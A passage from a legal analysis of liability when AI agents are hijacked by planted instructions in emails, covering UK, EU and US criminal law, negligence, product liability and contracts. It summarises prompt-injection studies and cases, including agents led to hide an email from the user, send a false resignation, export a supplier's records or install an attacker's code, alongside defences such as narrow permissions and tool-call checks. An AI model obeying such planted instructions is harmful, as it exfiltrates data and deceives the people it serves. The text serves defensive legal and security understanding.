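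Section 3ZA contains a more serious offence, which covers unauthorized acts that cause or create a significant risk of serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Recklessness is also enough for this offence, and the act need not cause the damage directly. The offence could apply to somebody who planted instructions for agents that help to run a hospital or a power network. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the offence endangers lives or national security.

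Section 3A prohibits making or supplying an "article" intended for use in a computer misuse offence, and defines articles to include data in electronic form. A file of planted instructions fits that definition whether or not an English sentence counts as a program. Somebody who writes such text and sells it to A could be guilty without ever using it. The Australian charge against one of the alleged TeamPCP hackers is comparable.

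Section 3A also covers anyone who supplies an article believing that it is likely to be used in an offence. V knows that attackers will hijack some of the agents it sells, but it can argue that any one customer's agent is much more likely to be used only for ordinary tasks such as summarising mail. A researcher who publishes a working set of planted instructions has more reason to worry, because attackers are among the most likely readers.

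### Reform of the British Act

R, the researcher who emailed D a hidden instruction to visit a web page, may already be guilty under section 1. He caused D's computer to run a program, knowing that D had not consented. The Act contains no defence for good-faith research, an omission that has dominated the debate about reforming it. The parliamentary record in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) shows that in February 2026 the opposition proposed an amendment to another bill that would have required the government to review whether section 1 needs a defence.

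In May the government promised to update the Act. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) describes plans for new police powers, including a Cyber Crime Risk Order, and for helping security professionals protect computer systems. The changes are to come in a National Security Bill. *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government is now expected to introduce the bill in 2027. Some people in the field fear that the proposals would still leave researchers unprotected. Until Parliament passes the bill, the 1990 definitions of access and consent still apply.

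The government is dealing with AI agents mostly by other means. In October it said it would begin preparing for major incidents involving agents and consider rules on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). It also plans to consult next year on who should be liable for cyber breaches.

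### Infringing a security measure

*Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires every EU member state except Denmark to have hacking laws that meet its minimum standards. It doesn't create crimes itself, so a prosecutor in Paris or Warsaw would charge A under national law, which may be stricter.

Article 3 requires states to punish intentional access "without right" to any part of an information system, but only where the offender gets in "by infringing a security measure", a condition the British offence does not have. A would argue that he infringed no security measure, because D's agent logged in to S's system with the password S had issued and S's security worked as intended.

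Article 7 of the directive suggests that using a correct password can infringe a security measure. It requires states to punish people who supply passwords intending that somebody will use them to commit illegal access, and that rule would make little sense otherwise. The login exists to keep out people whom S hasn't admitted, and A gets past it by making D's agent use D's password for him, much as a thief would with a stolen one. The argument is weaker if S let every buyer see the customer records once logged in. A's lawyer can also reply that "infringing" implies breaking or evading a barrier, and that a court should not stretch a criminal offence.

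A prosecutor might instead argue that the security measure is whatever V built to stop its agent from following strangers' instructions. A filter that scans incoming mail for planted text is a good candidate because it is a separate barrier with an obvious purpose. The model's own training is a more doubtful candidate, for the same reasons it is hard to find gates inside a language model.

Copying is difficult to punish under the directive's other offences. Article 5 covers deleting, damaging, altering or suppressing data, and Article 4 covers serious interference with a system's operation, so neither applies to copying a file. Article 6 covers intercepting data in transit. Whether the EU minimum covers either theft of data therefore depends on the security-measure requirement.

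Installing A's code fits better, since it will usually alter settings or files on D's server, which is data interference. The directive's introductory recitals describe infecting computers to control them remotely as conduct that the directive is meant to criminalise. The recitals refer to botnets, which are large groups of hijacked machines, but A's code gives him the same kind of control over a single machine.

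If the agent ignores the email, A may escape liability in some member states, because the directive requires them to punish attempts at system or data interference but not attempts at illegal access.

The recitals also give D some protection by excluding criminal liability where a person doesn't know that access is unauthorized, or where access is unauthorized only because it breaches a contract or terms of service. If S's login gave access to the customer records and only a contract clause limited D to placing orders, breaching that clause should not make D criminally liable. US law after Van Buren is similar.

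### Companies that fail to supervise

D seems more exposed under Article 10 of the directive, which requires states to hold a company liable if poor supervision by its leaders made an offence possible. D connected an agent to a supplier's system and let it act without anyone approving each step, which sounds like poor supervision.

But the rule also requires that the offender be a person under the company's authority and commit the offence for the company's benefit. A is not under D's authority, and he took the records for himself. The agent is under D's control, but it is not a person and cannot have the intention that the offences require. The employee is under D's authority but committed no offence. D is also one of A's victims, because it lost its own files and control of its server.

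The rule would apply if D's staff were the attackers. Suppose a buyer at D hides instructions in an order so that S's agent sends back the prices S charges D's competitors. The buyer has committed the offence, D benefits from it, and D may be liable if its managers failed to exercise proper control. If a person in a leading position commits the offence, the penalties may go beyond fines to include closing the establishment used for it or winding up the company.

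A separate recital comes much closer to D's actual failing. It encourages, but does not require, states to make companies liable if they have clearly failed to protect themselves against cyberattacks, and it leaves the form of liability to each state. EU rules on defective products, data protection and AI impose separate obligations.

### The Budapest and UN conventions

The directive builds on the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, which the United States and Britain have joined. The convention requires countries to punish intentional access to a computer system without right, but lets them limit the offence to cases where the offender infringed a security measure. British and EU rules can therefore differ on that point and still follow the convention. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December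 2024, gives countries the same choice.

The Budapest Convention also has an offence of computer-related fraud, which could apply if planted instructions make an agent pay money to the attacker. It covers causing somebody to lose property by entering data or interfering with a computer, with the dishonest aim of making an economic gain. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a person was deceived. Like the directive, the two conventions don't make A guilty of anything until a country has put the offence into its own law.

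### The three acts compared

The table applies these rules to A and adds the case in which the agent ignores his email.

| Act | United States | United Kingdom | EU minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending D's files to A | Section 1030(a)(2), if A's lack of permission counts rather than the agent's login | Section 1 | Illegal access, if A infringed a security measure |
| Installing A's code on D's server | Section 1030(a)(5)(A), if the installation is damage | Section 1, and section 3 if A intended or risked impairment | Data interference, if the code alters data |
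| Copying S's customer records | Section 1030(a)(2), probably with § 2(b) | Section 1 | Illegal access, though less clearly if every buyer could see the records |
| None, because the agent ignores the email | Attempt | Section 1 | No duty to punish an attempt to get data |

A may not be able to choose which country's law applies to him. British courts can try him for the section 1 offence if he was in the country when he acted, or if the data he wanted was on a computer there. EU states must likewise claim jurisdiction over attacks on systems in their territory, wherever the attacker was. If D is in Ohio and S keeps its customer records in Manchester, A could win the American argument about authorization and still face prosecution in England. This would help prosecutors more than S, because the British Act, unlike the CFAA, gives victims no right to sue.

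## When a deployer is negligent

S wants compensation, and D is the obvious company to ask. Nobody at D meant to enter S's customer records, but a negligence claim doesn't require that. S would have to prove that:

1. D owed it a duty of care;
2. D breached the duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have taken;
3. the breach caused S's harm; and
4. the law compensates that kind of harm.

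A court would look at how D's managers and engineers chose the agent, what they connected it to and how they supervised it. Negligence is mostly state law in the United States, and the states disagree, especially about the fourth requirement.

D's own customers, as well as S, could bring a claim against D. The files that the agent sent to A may contain personal details that these customers gave to D, and they can argue that D failed to protect those details.

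### Duty to customers and duty to a supplier

The best authority for D's customers is a case about employees, *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). According to the complaint, thieves took the names, social security numbers and bank details of all 62,000 current and former employees of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) and used them to file fraudulent tax returns. UPMC had required the information as a condition of employment and had allegedly kept it on internet-connected computers without proper encryption, firewalls or authentication. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court revived the negligence claim after two lower courts had rejected it.

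UPMC argued that it merely possessed the data and that criminals had created the danger. Baer disagreed, reasoning that people who do something that puts others at risk must take reasonable care to protect them, and that UPMC had created such a risk by collecting the data and storing it where hackers could reach it. He saw this as an old duty applied to new facts, so the court didn't have to weigh the policy arguments for creating a new one. Because the case had not gone to trial, the court assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether UPMC had been careless. According to Ropes & Gray (2019), this was the first state supreme court decision to formally recognise an employer's duty of this kind.

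D's customers can make much the same argument. D collected their details and then gave access to them to an agent that reads strangers' email, which is arguably riskier than what UPMC did. D might reply that UPMC's employees had to hand over their data to keep their jobs, while its own customers could have gone elsewhere. That distinction seems weak, because the court relied mainly on the fact that UPMC collected and stored the data.

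Not every court would agree that there is a duty. In Cooney v. Chicago Public Schools (2010), a mailing disclosed the personal information of the more than 1,700 former school employees who were sent it. An Illinois appeals court refused to recognise a new duty to safeguard such information, because the legislature had already addressed the subject and required only that victims be notified. Pennsylvania had a similar notification law, but Baer thought that a duty to tell people about a breach had no bearing on whether a company must try to prevent one.

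S's claim is less like Dittman, because S stored the customer records itself. But D created a risk by giving S's login to an agent that took in text from anyone who emailed, which opened a new way into S's system. On the Pennsylvania court's reasoning, that should be enough for D to owe S a duty. D would answer that S decided what the login could open, but that is a better reason to reduce S's compensation than to deny it entirely. S's customers, whose details A now has, are further removed from D because D had no dealings with them.

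The closest claims now before the courts are those against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face was an outsider, like S, but nobody had hijacked OpenAI's agents. The advocacy group that sued says the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general, who sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, argues that internet users should not bear the cost of protecting themselves (EconoTimes, 2026, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*). Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

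D can also object that it has no general duty to protect others from criminals. That is the usual rule, but it has exceptions. A hotel must take care to protect its guests against foreseeable hazards, including crime, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *Shadday, Miranda v. Omni Hotel Mgmt* (2007) explains. Even without a relationship like that between hotel and guest, a defendant can owe a duty if its own act exposed somebody to a high risk of crime. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that judges often follow, gives the example of property that offers a criminal a peculiar temptation or opportunity. An agent that holds S's login and sometimes follows strangers' instructions fits that description well.

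### How often planted instructions succeed

S must then show that the danger was serious enough for a reasonable company to act on. The best public measurement comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 contestants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios involving office assistants, coding agents and agents that operate a computer screen, among others. In one, a user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message tells the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful act and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

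After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack. One template, which tells the model that it is in a simulation with a control panel, worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios with only small changes.

D could fairly object that the contestants, unlike A, could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, not as a measure of how often real attacks succeed. The models also date from 2025, and vendors report much lower rates for newer ones. But an attacker can try more than once. At a 0.5% success rate, someone who sends a hundred different messages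 has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a live agent running OpenClaw on a real machine, with working email and chat accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. It tried 169 attacks on each of five models, and between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model. For attacks by email, the range was 2% to 20%. Attacks through group chats succeeded every time, because OpenClaw passed messages from anyone in the group to the model as if the user had written them. Choosing the most resistant model would not have protected a deployer from these group chat attacks.

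The researchers then added two defences. One searched incoming text for suspicious instructions, and the other checked each tool call against fixed rules before it ran, then allowed it, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. No attack succeeded against the one model they tested with these defences, which interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. This is useful evidence for S that protection need not be very disruptive. However, Zhao and colleagues designed the rules with these attacks in mind and don't claim that they work more generally. They also counted an attack as stopped once it was sent for human review, so the result assumes that the reviewer would reject it.

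*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that other defences, which stopped almost all planted instructions, still failed up to half the time when the attacker's text was disguised as trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender.

### A flaw that may be permanent

Since December 2025, it has been difficult for D to defend waiting for vendors to fix the problem. That month the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning by David C, one of its technical directors. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no built-in separation between commands and data, and he thinks prompt injection may therefore never be fixed as fully as SQL injection can be. He says companies should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit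 what those attacks can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may not be a good use for a language model.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly concluded, about the company's own browser agent, that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", much like online scams aimed at people. OpenAI had trained a model to invent attacks, and it trained the agent to resist the ones it found. In one, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

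Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give a more general reason for pessimism. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if this is true, but if it is false, the same email is an attack. An agent that can't check has to trust all such claims or reject them all. They argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

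Their experiments support the first half of that claim. Two programs for detecting planted instructions did about as well as guessing at identifying emails that falsely claimed authority. An automated attacker that adapted its story to the situation succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of standard attacks.

The argument is strongest for an agent that must decide using only what it has read. A call to the head of department, or a check in the company's approval system, would show which email was false. A company can also accept a rule that blocks some legitimate requests. D's agent has no ordinary reason to export S's customer list while summarising mail, so D would have lost almost nothing by making that impossible, and this would have prevented the theft from S even if the flaw in the model is permanent.

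The lower courts in Dittman had been sympathetic to the defence that no security measure works perfectly. The intermediate appeals court thought it unnecessary to make employers spend more on security when breaches could not be prevented altogether. Judge Musmanno, dissenting, replied that a duty doesn't have to prevent all harm to be worth imposing. S can make the same reply. If D knew that no filter was reliable, it had more reason to limit what the agent could reach.

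### Reasonable care without a reliable filter

The most useful precaution is probably to give the agent fewer permissions. David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another programmer: while a model is processing somebody's text, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. D would never let A log in to S's ordering system, so an agent that is reading A's email should not be able to either. D could also ask S for a login that only places orders. With both measures in place, even an agent completely hijacked by A's email could not reach the customer records.

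D can also keep outside text away from the part of the agent that acts. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes a system that divides the work between two models. One plans and uses the tools but sees only trusted content, while the other reads emails and web posts but has no tools. A program checks anything the second model passes on against an independent trusted source. In the paper's tests no attack succeeded, and on one set of tasks the agent finished 86.2% of its work, compared with 18.5% for an earlier design. The method assumes that the user has listed the websites and contacts to trust, and that no attacker has taken over one of them. A small company might not have been able to buy such a system when A's email arrived, and a court shouldn't expect D to have used a technique that existed only in a laboratory.

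Limits on outgoing traffic are an older and cheaper precaution. If the agent can send data only to addresses D has approved, A may get it to collect the files but won't receive them. The limits have to cover every route out, including image links like the one that leaked mail from Superhuman.

Many companies would think first of requiring human approval, but it fails in several ways. People who receive a stream of requests start to approve them without looking, as Seip and colleagues point out. A hijacked agent may also give a false but plausible account of what it is doing, and the harmful actions in the public competition resembled the agent's normal work. Some commands never reach a person, as happened with Snowflake's agent. An approval step works better if it is reserved for a few serious actions, and if ordinary software, not the agent, generates the request. A reviewer would find it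 hard to approve "Send 4,000 customer records to an address D has never used" without thinking about it.

If D's employee approves something that plainly looks wrong, D will usually be liable for that too, because employers are responsible for their employees' negligence at work. In the running example, the employee was not careless, because she asked only for a summary. OpenAI advises users against giving agents broad orders such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

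D can use logs to prevent later thefts, though not the first. David C suggests recording tool calls and perhaps everything the model reads and writes, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failed ones leave traces. These records are too long for a person to read, so D also needs software that raises an alarm. Regulators may require some of these measures. If the agent's design made them impossible, D may have a separate complaint against V.

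### Weighing the cost of a precaution

D only had to take the precautions a reasonable company would have taken. The best-known test for this comes from Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. A barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and nobody noticed the leak until the barge sank.

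Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if B is less than P multiplied by L. He added that the risk varied with time and place, and was greater in a crowded harbour or when a storm threatened. By the same reasoning, the risk from an AI agent is greater when it reads a mailbox that anyone can write to, or when an attack on the same product has been published.

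Suppose that D's agent receives four hostile messages a year, that each has a 5% chance of hijacking it, and that a hijacking causes a loss of $3 million. These figures are only illustrative. The expected harm is:

4 × 0.05 × $3,000,000 = $600,000 a year

An approval step would cost D $150,000 a year and cut the success rate to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $600,000 to $60,000, a saving of $540,000, so leaving the step out looks negligent. If a hijacking would cost only $200,000, the step would reduce expected harm from $40,000 to $4,000. That saves $36,000, much less than the step costs, so D can reasonably do without it.

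The result is very sensitive to the inputs. In the table, the cost of the step stays at $150,000 and the loss at $3 million, while the other figures vary.

| Situation | Hostile messages a year | Success rate without and with the step | Yearly harm prevented | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4 | 5% and 0.5% | $540,000 | Yes |
| Tired staff approve most requests unread | 4 | 5% and 4% | $120,000 | No |
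| D uses a more resistant model | 4 | 0.5% and 0.05% | $54,000 | No |
| Resistant model, but attacks become common | 40 | 0.5% and 0.05% | $540,000 | Yes |

The number of hostile messages is the least reliable input. Researchers can measure how often an agent obeys planted instructions, but D can't easily know how many the agent will receive, and failed attempts may leave no visible sign. The success rate also varies with the attacker's skill and with how D has set up the agent.

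The loss must include everyone's foreseeable harm, not just D's. A manager at D might estimate that a hijacking would cost the company $200,000 and decide against the approval step. If S and the customers would lose another $2.8 million, the manager has used the wrong figure. Some harms are also hard to express in money. In McCarty v. Pheasant Run (1987), Judge Posner used the formula to reject a claim by a woman assaulted in her hotel room by an intruder who had entered through an unlocked door. In a rewritten dissent, *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc*, Brenner Johnson (2020) objects that courts often undervalue the loss in such cases. Publishing a customer's medical letters is a much smaller wrong than an assault, but the harm it does has no market price either.

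A cheaper precaution can also change the answer. Suppose D could restrict its login to placing orders for $10,000, reducing the loss from a hijacking from $3 million to $200,000. That would save $560,000 in expected harm, more than the approval step would. With the login restricted, adding the approval step would save only another $36,000. If D took neither precaution, S's lawyers would do better to argue that D should have restricted the login than that it should have required approval.

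Judges rarely do this arithmetic, and Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions. The test is still a good guide to what the lawyers will argue about. D may also say that other companies run agents without any of these precautions. Common practice is relevant but not always a defence. Hand reviewed an 1843 case in which a court held a schooner liable for damage in a gale because its owners had left nobody aboard, although this was the custom in that harbour.

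### Whether more care would have prevented the theft

S must also prove that the missing precaution would have made a difference. In the hotel case from 2007, some of the three guards were not on duty when the attack began. The Seventh Circuit noted that even if all three had been working, none would have noticed the attack unless they happened to be near the lifts.

With the original figures, S can meet this requirement. A step that cuts the success rate from 5% to 0.5% stops nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, so it would probably have stopped this one. But suppose the step would only have cut the rate to 3%. D would still have been careless to leave it out, because it would have saved $240,000 a year. Yet it would have stopped only two out of five attacks that would otherwise succeed, so S could not show from the statistics alone that it would more likely than not have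 stopped A's attack. S would need evidence about this particular attack, such as a log from which a court could tell what an approver would have seen.

D also argues that A caused the theft. Under the Restatement, a deliberate crime normally breaks the causal chain between a careless act and the harm, unless the careless person realised, or should have realised, that they were creating an opportunity for such a crime and that somebody might take it. Baer relied on Ford v. Jeffries (1977), in which a dilapidated property caught fire and damaged the house next door. The owner could be liable whoever started the fire, because the state of the property had created an opportunity for that kind of trouble.

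A crime isn't foreseeable merely because somebody could have imagined it. The intermediate court noted in UPMC's favour that its employees had not alleged a specific threat to the hospital. The Supreme Court still let the claim proceed, because a criminal might well exploit the weaknesses the employees described.

In 2023 D could have argued that planted instructions were a curiosity known mainly to researchers. That argument is hard to make after the public warnings of December 2025 and the tests of 2026. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere*, an article in Law360, predicts that lawyers will now treat break-ins by AI agents as foreseeable, even when no one has hijacked the agent. D need not have foreseen A's exact wording or his interest in S. If A asked only for D's files and the agent copied S's records unprompted, the negligence claim is therefore simpler than the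 criminal case. A may not have intended the theft from S, but D should have expected a hijacked agent to misuse whatever access it had.

### Losses that a court may refuse to compensate

Even if S proves everything so far, S can still recover nothing, because many states have an economic-loss rule. This rule bars a negligence claim if the claimant lost money but suffered no physical injury or property damage. Its main purpose is to stop liability from spreading without limit. In Aikens v. Baltimore and Ohio Railroad (1985), a derailed train damaged a factory, the factory cut production, and its workers sued the railway for lost wages. A Pennsylvania court rejected their claim, fearing that otherwise everyone in the economic chain could sue.

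Data theft usually costs its victims only money. UPMC's employees had lost money through tax fraud, and the lower courts dismissed their claim under the economic loss rule. Baer held that in Pennsylvania the rule depends on the source of the duty. If the duty comes from a contract between the parties, the claimant has to sue under the contract. If the duty exists independently of a contract, the claimant can recover financial losses in negligence, as people already do from careless lawyers and accountants. UPMC's duty to look after the data did not come from a contract, so the claim could go ahead.

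Other courts have been stricter. In Sovereign Bank v. BJ's Wholesale Club (2008), a case about stolen computer data, a federal appeals court read Pennsylvania law as allowing only a narrow exception to the rule, for people who rely on professional advice. UPMC, the defendant, said that most jurisdictions had used the rule to dismiss negligence claims over data breaches. The court in its case made no such finding, but Baer acknowledged that some states bar all negligence claims for purely financial loss.

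In a state that follows Dittman, D's customers have a reasonable claim for money that A stole using their details. Customers whose details A has not yet misused are in a weaker position, because the US Supreme Court held in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) that a mere risk of future harm isn't enough to sue for damages in federal court.

S has a harder case, even in Pennsylvania, because it has a contract with D. If that contract says how D may use the login, a court could decide that D's duty comes from the contract and that S must sue under it, subject to any limit on damages it contains. S would reply that everyone has a duty not to expose other people's computers to hackers, with or without a contract. Judges may have less sympathy for a business than for hospital employees. In Excavation Technologies v. Columbia Gas (2009), a gas company marked its underground pipes wrongly and a contractor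 lost money when it hit them. The Pennsylvania court refused to make the gas company pay, partly because contractors can protect themselves. S could have protected itself with a contract term that barred AI agents from using the login or made D pay for any misuse.

In stricter states, S would have to show property damage. Copying does not change S's records, so the theft alone is unlikely to qualify. If the agent had also deleted the records, S could argue that D had damaged S's property, although courts might not regard data as property for this purpose.

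Any compensation may also be smaller than S's loss. The owner of the Anna C sought compensation for the damage to its barge, but had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking because its employee had been absent. Most states now reduce damages in a similar way when the victim was partly at fault. If S had let every buyer who logged in see its whole customer list, D would ask the jury to make S bear part of the loss.

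## When the vendor or model developer must pay

If D can't pay, or wasn't careless, S will seek compensation from V, which sold the agent, and M, which trained the model inside it. S can't use the CFAA for this, because the last sentence of section 1030(g) bars lawsuits under that subsection for "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware."

Congress added the sentence in 2001, two years after laptop owners brought a class action claiming that faulty code in Toshiba's floppy disk controllers could corrupt their data. They argued that selling a machine with that code was a "transmission" that caused damage. Toshiba and NEC asked the court to reject the CFAA claims before trial, but Judge Heartfield let them go ahead in *Order Denying Motions for Partial Summary Judgment*. Toshiba settled for about $2.1 billion. Without the bar, S could try the same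 argument against V, which supplied its software knowing that the software sometimes follows planted instructions.

A case against Apple is closer to V's position. iPhone owners complained that Apple had designed a platform that let other companies' apps collect their personal information. According to ZwillGen's *Class Dismissed Plaintiffs in Apple iPhone Privacy Case Have No Standing*, the court quoted the bar and held that negligent software design can't support a CFAA claim. V also designed something that outsiders could misuse, so it should get the same protection.

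The bar doesn't protect a company that deliberately alters other people's computers. *Stretched Beyond the Breaking Point* (2019) describes a later case about updates that slowed Apple devices with ageing batteries. The court let the owners' CFAA claim proceed because they had adequately alleged that Apple knowingly sent the code. Unlike Apple, which chose what its updates did, V never wanted its agent to obey A.

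The bar covers only lawsuits under the CFAA, so state law on negligence, defective products and consumer protection still applies. But state claims can fail for other reasons. In the iPhone case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later dismissed the negligence claim against Apple too.

V might also rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content. Proskauer describes a case in which a court used it to dismiss claims, including a CFAA claim, over a cryptocurrency app in Apple's store. V could argue that A's email is also somebody else's content. The argument seems weak, because S is complaining that V's product acted on the email, not that V published it.

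### Is an AI agent a product?

S could sue V for negligence, as it could D, or for selling a defective product. Under product liability law, a seller can be liable in many states even if it took reasonable care. The law distinguishes manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle, from bad designs and inadequate warnings. V's agent worked as V had built it, so S would have to argue that the design or the warnings were defective.

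Product liability developed around physical goods, and American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be one if it fails to do what it was designed to do. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Both decisions help S, because its complaint is about what the agent did with a login, not about anything the agent wrote.

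People suing AI companies now often plead product liability. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT caused their teenage son's death by suicide, and their claims against OpenAI include defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads both theories twice, once as strict liability and once as negligence. Adding the negligence claims is sensible while the law is unsettled, because a court can still hear them if it decides software isn't a product.

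S has a more basic problem with strict liability, which normally compensates people for injuries and damaged property, not for purely financial loss. Copying S's records did not damage them. S is therefore better off suing V for negligence in a state such as Pennsylvania, where the economic-loss rule is less strict. Scott (2008) asked in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software* whether the time for such claims had come. Courts assess negligent-design claims much as they assess design-defect claims, by asking whether the maker should have built the product differently.

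### A weakness that nobody can remove

Under the Restatement of Torts, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. The claimant usually has to identify the alternative and show that it was practical when the product was sold. Some states, including California, also let a claimant prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

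M can argue that no alternative exists, because nobody knows how to train a language model that never follows planted instructions. An older version of the Restatement has a category for "unavoidably unsafe" products, such as the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious harm but was worth giving to people who would otherwise die. A seller of such a product isn't strictly liable if it prepares the product properly and gives an adequate warning.

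The comparison works fairly well for the model alone, but not for V's agent. The vaccine had to enter the patient's body to work, but an agent can summarise mail without being able to install software or export a supplier's customer list. An alternative design only has to reduce the danger. V could have sold the agent with access only to the mailbox and made D switch on any other access. It could also have checked tool calls with ordinary software, as Zhao and colleagues did in tests where the checks interrupted very little normal work.

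V would reply that customers buy agents because they don't have to approve everything. This objection has some force, since approval steps are a poor alternative if they make the agent nearly useless or if every customer turns them off. It is a weaker objection to narrow permissions.

The consumer-expectations test looks easier for S to meet. Few people expect that asking for a mail summary will give a stranger their supplier's customer records. But courts mostly reserve that test for products ordinary people understand from experience, and V would argue that ordinary people have no settled expectations about AI agents. V could add that vendors and government agencies have warned about planted instructions since 2025.

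### Separating V's choices from M's

V decides which tools and permissions the agent has when D installs it, which actions need approval, and how outside text reaches the model. M decides how to train the model and what to tell V about its weaknesses. The documented attacks show why a court should consider these decisions separately. Better training might have prevented an individual attack on OpenClaw through a group chat, or on Snowflake's agent through its list of harmless commands, but neither flaw was in the model.

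M is more likely to be held liable if its model is much less resistant to attacks than other models. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, the least resistant model obeyed planted instructions about 17 times as often as the most resistant one. S could use that gap as evidence that better training was feasible. M could answer that its model was cheaper or better at other tasks, and that a product isn't defective merely because somebody sells a safer one.

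The Restatement also limits the liability of companies that supply components. A supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the finished product and this made the product defective. A company that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of customers doesn't know that V will connect it to a server with no restrictions. M would have a much weaker defence if its engineers had helped V design the agent. If M also sells the agent, it is responsible for the choices made in building both the model and the agent.

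D's own changes to the agent also affect who is liable. Suppose V requires approval before the agent exports data, and D's administrator turns this off because the prompts are annoying. S would then have a good claim against D and a poor one against V, unless V had encouraged customers to turn the setting off. If V offered no approval setting, more of the blame belongs to V, because D could not have used one.

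### What a warning achieves

A failure-to-warn claim requires a foreseeable danger that the seller should have disclosed but didn't, and proof that a proper warning would have changed what happened. A hidden sentence in an email could redirect the agent, and a buyer can't tell this from the mail summaries it produces, so V clearly has something to disclose.

General disclaimers are unlikely to be enough. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a clause from Anthropic's terms: "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended." Someone who read only this clause might expect mistakes, but would not learn that a stranger can give the agent orders. A useful warning would appear when D connects the agent to its mailbox. It would explain that anyone who can email D may be able to control the agent, and recommend removing logins the agent doesn't need.

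OpenAI's public warning about its browser agent came closer to this because it named the danger. If V had given D a similar warning, D would struggle to claim that V hid the risk. Courts also expect business buyers with technical staff to understand more than ordinary consumers do. S could then argue that D connected the agent to S's system after V had warned it of the risk.

But a warning does not excuse a design that V could easily have improved. Under the Restatement, a seller that can reasonably design a risk out of a product should do so instead of warning about it. A company can't sell a saw without a guard and rely on a label telling people to be careful. The warning is least persuasive as a defense against S, which never bought the agent, never saw V's documentation and had no way to change the settings. The warning shifts responsibility from V to D only for precautions that D could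 realistically have taken.

### What V and D can agree between themselves

Contracts may matter more than any of this when D tries to recover its own losses from V. Software contracts commonly protect the seller in three ways. Under a disclaimer, the seller makes no promise about how well the product works. A cap limits what the seller must pay, often to one year's fees. An indemnity requires the customer to cover claims that others bring against the seller.

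Under an earlier version of its commercial terms, Anthropic supplied trial services "as-is", described them as unsuitable for production use and disclaimed responsibility for customers' reliance on them. In *User Indemnification of Anthropic Parties*, ConductAtlas identifies a clause in Anthropic's API terms that requires customers to indemnify the company, and counts similar clauses on 233 of the 352 platforms it tracks. ConductAtlas also reads Anthropic's consumer terms as making users fully responsible for what the company's agent does, but notes that the extent of users' liability for an AI's actions is unsettled.

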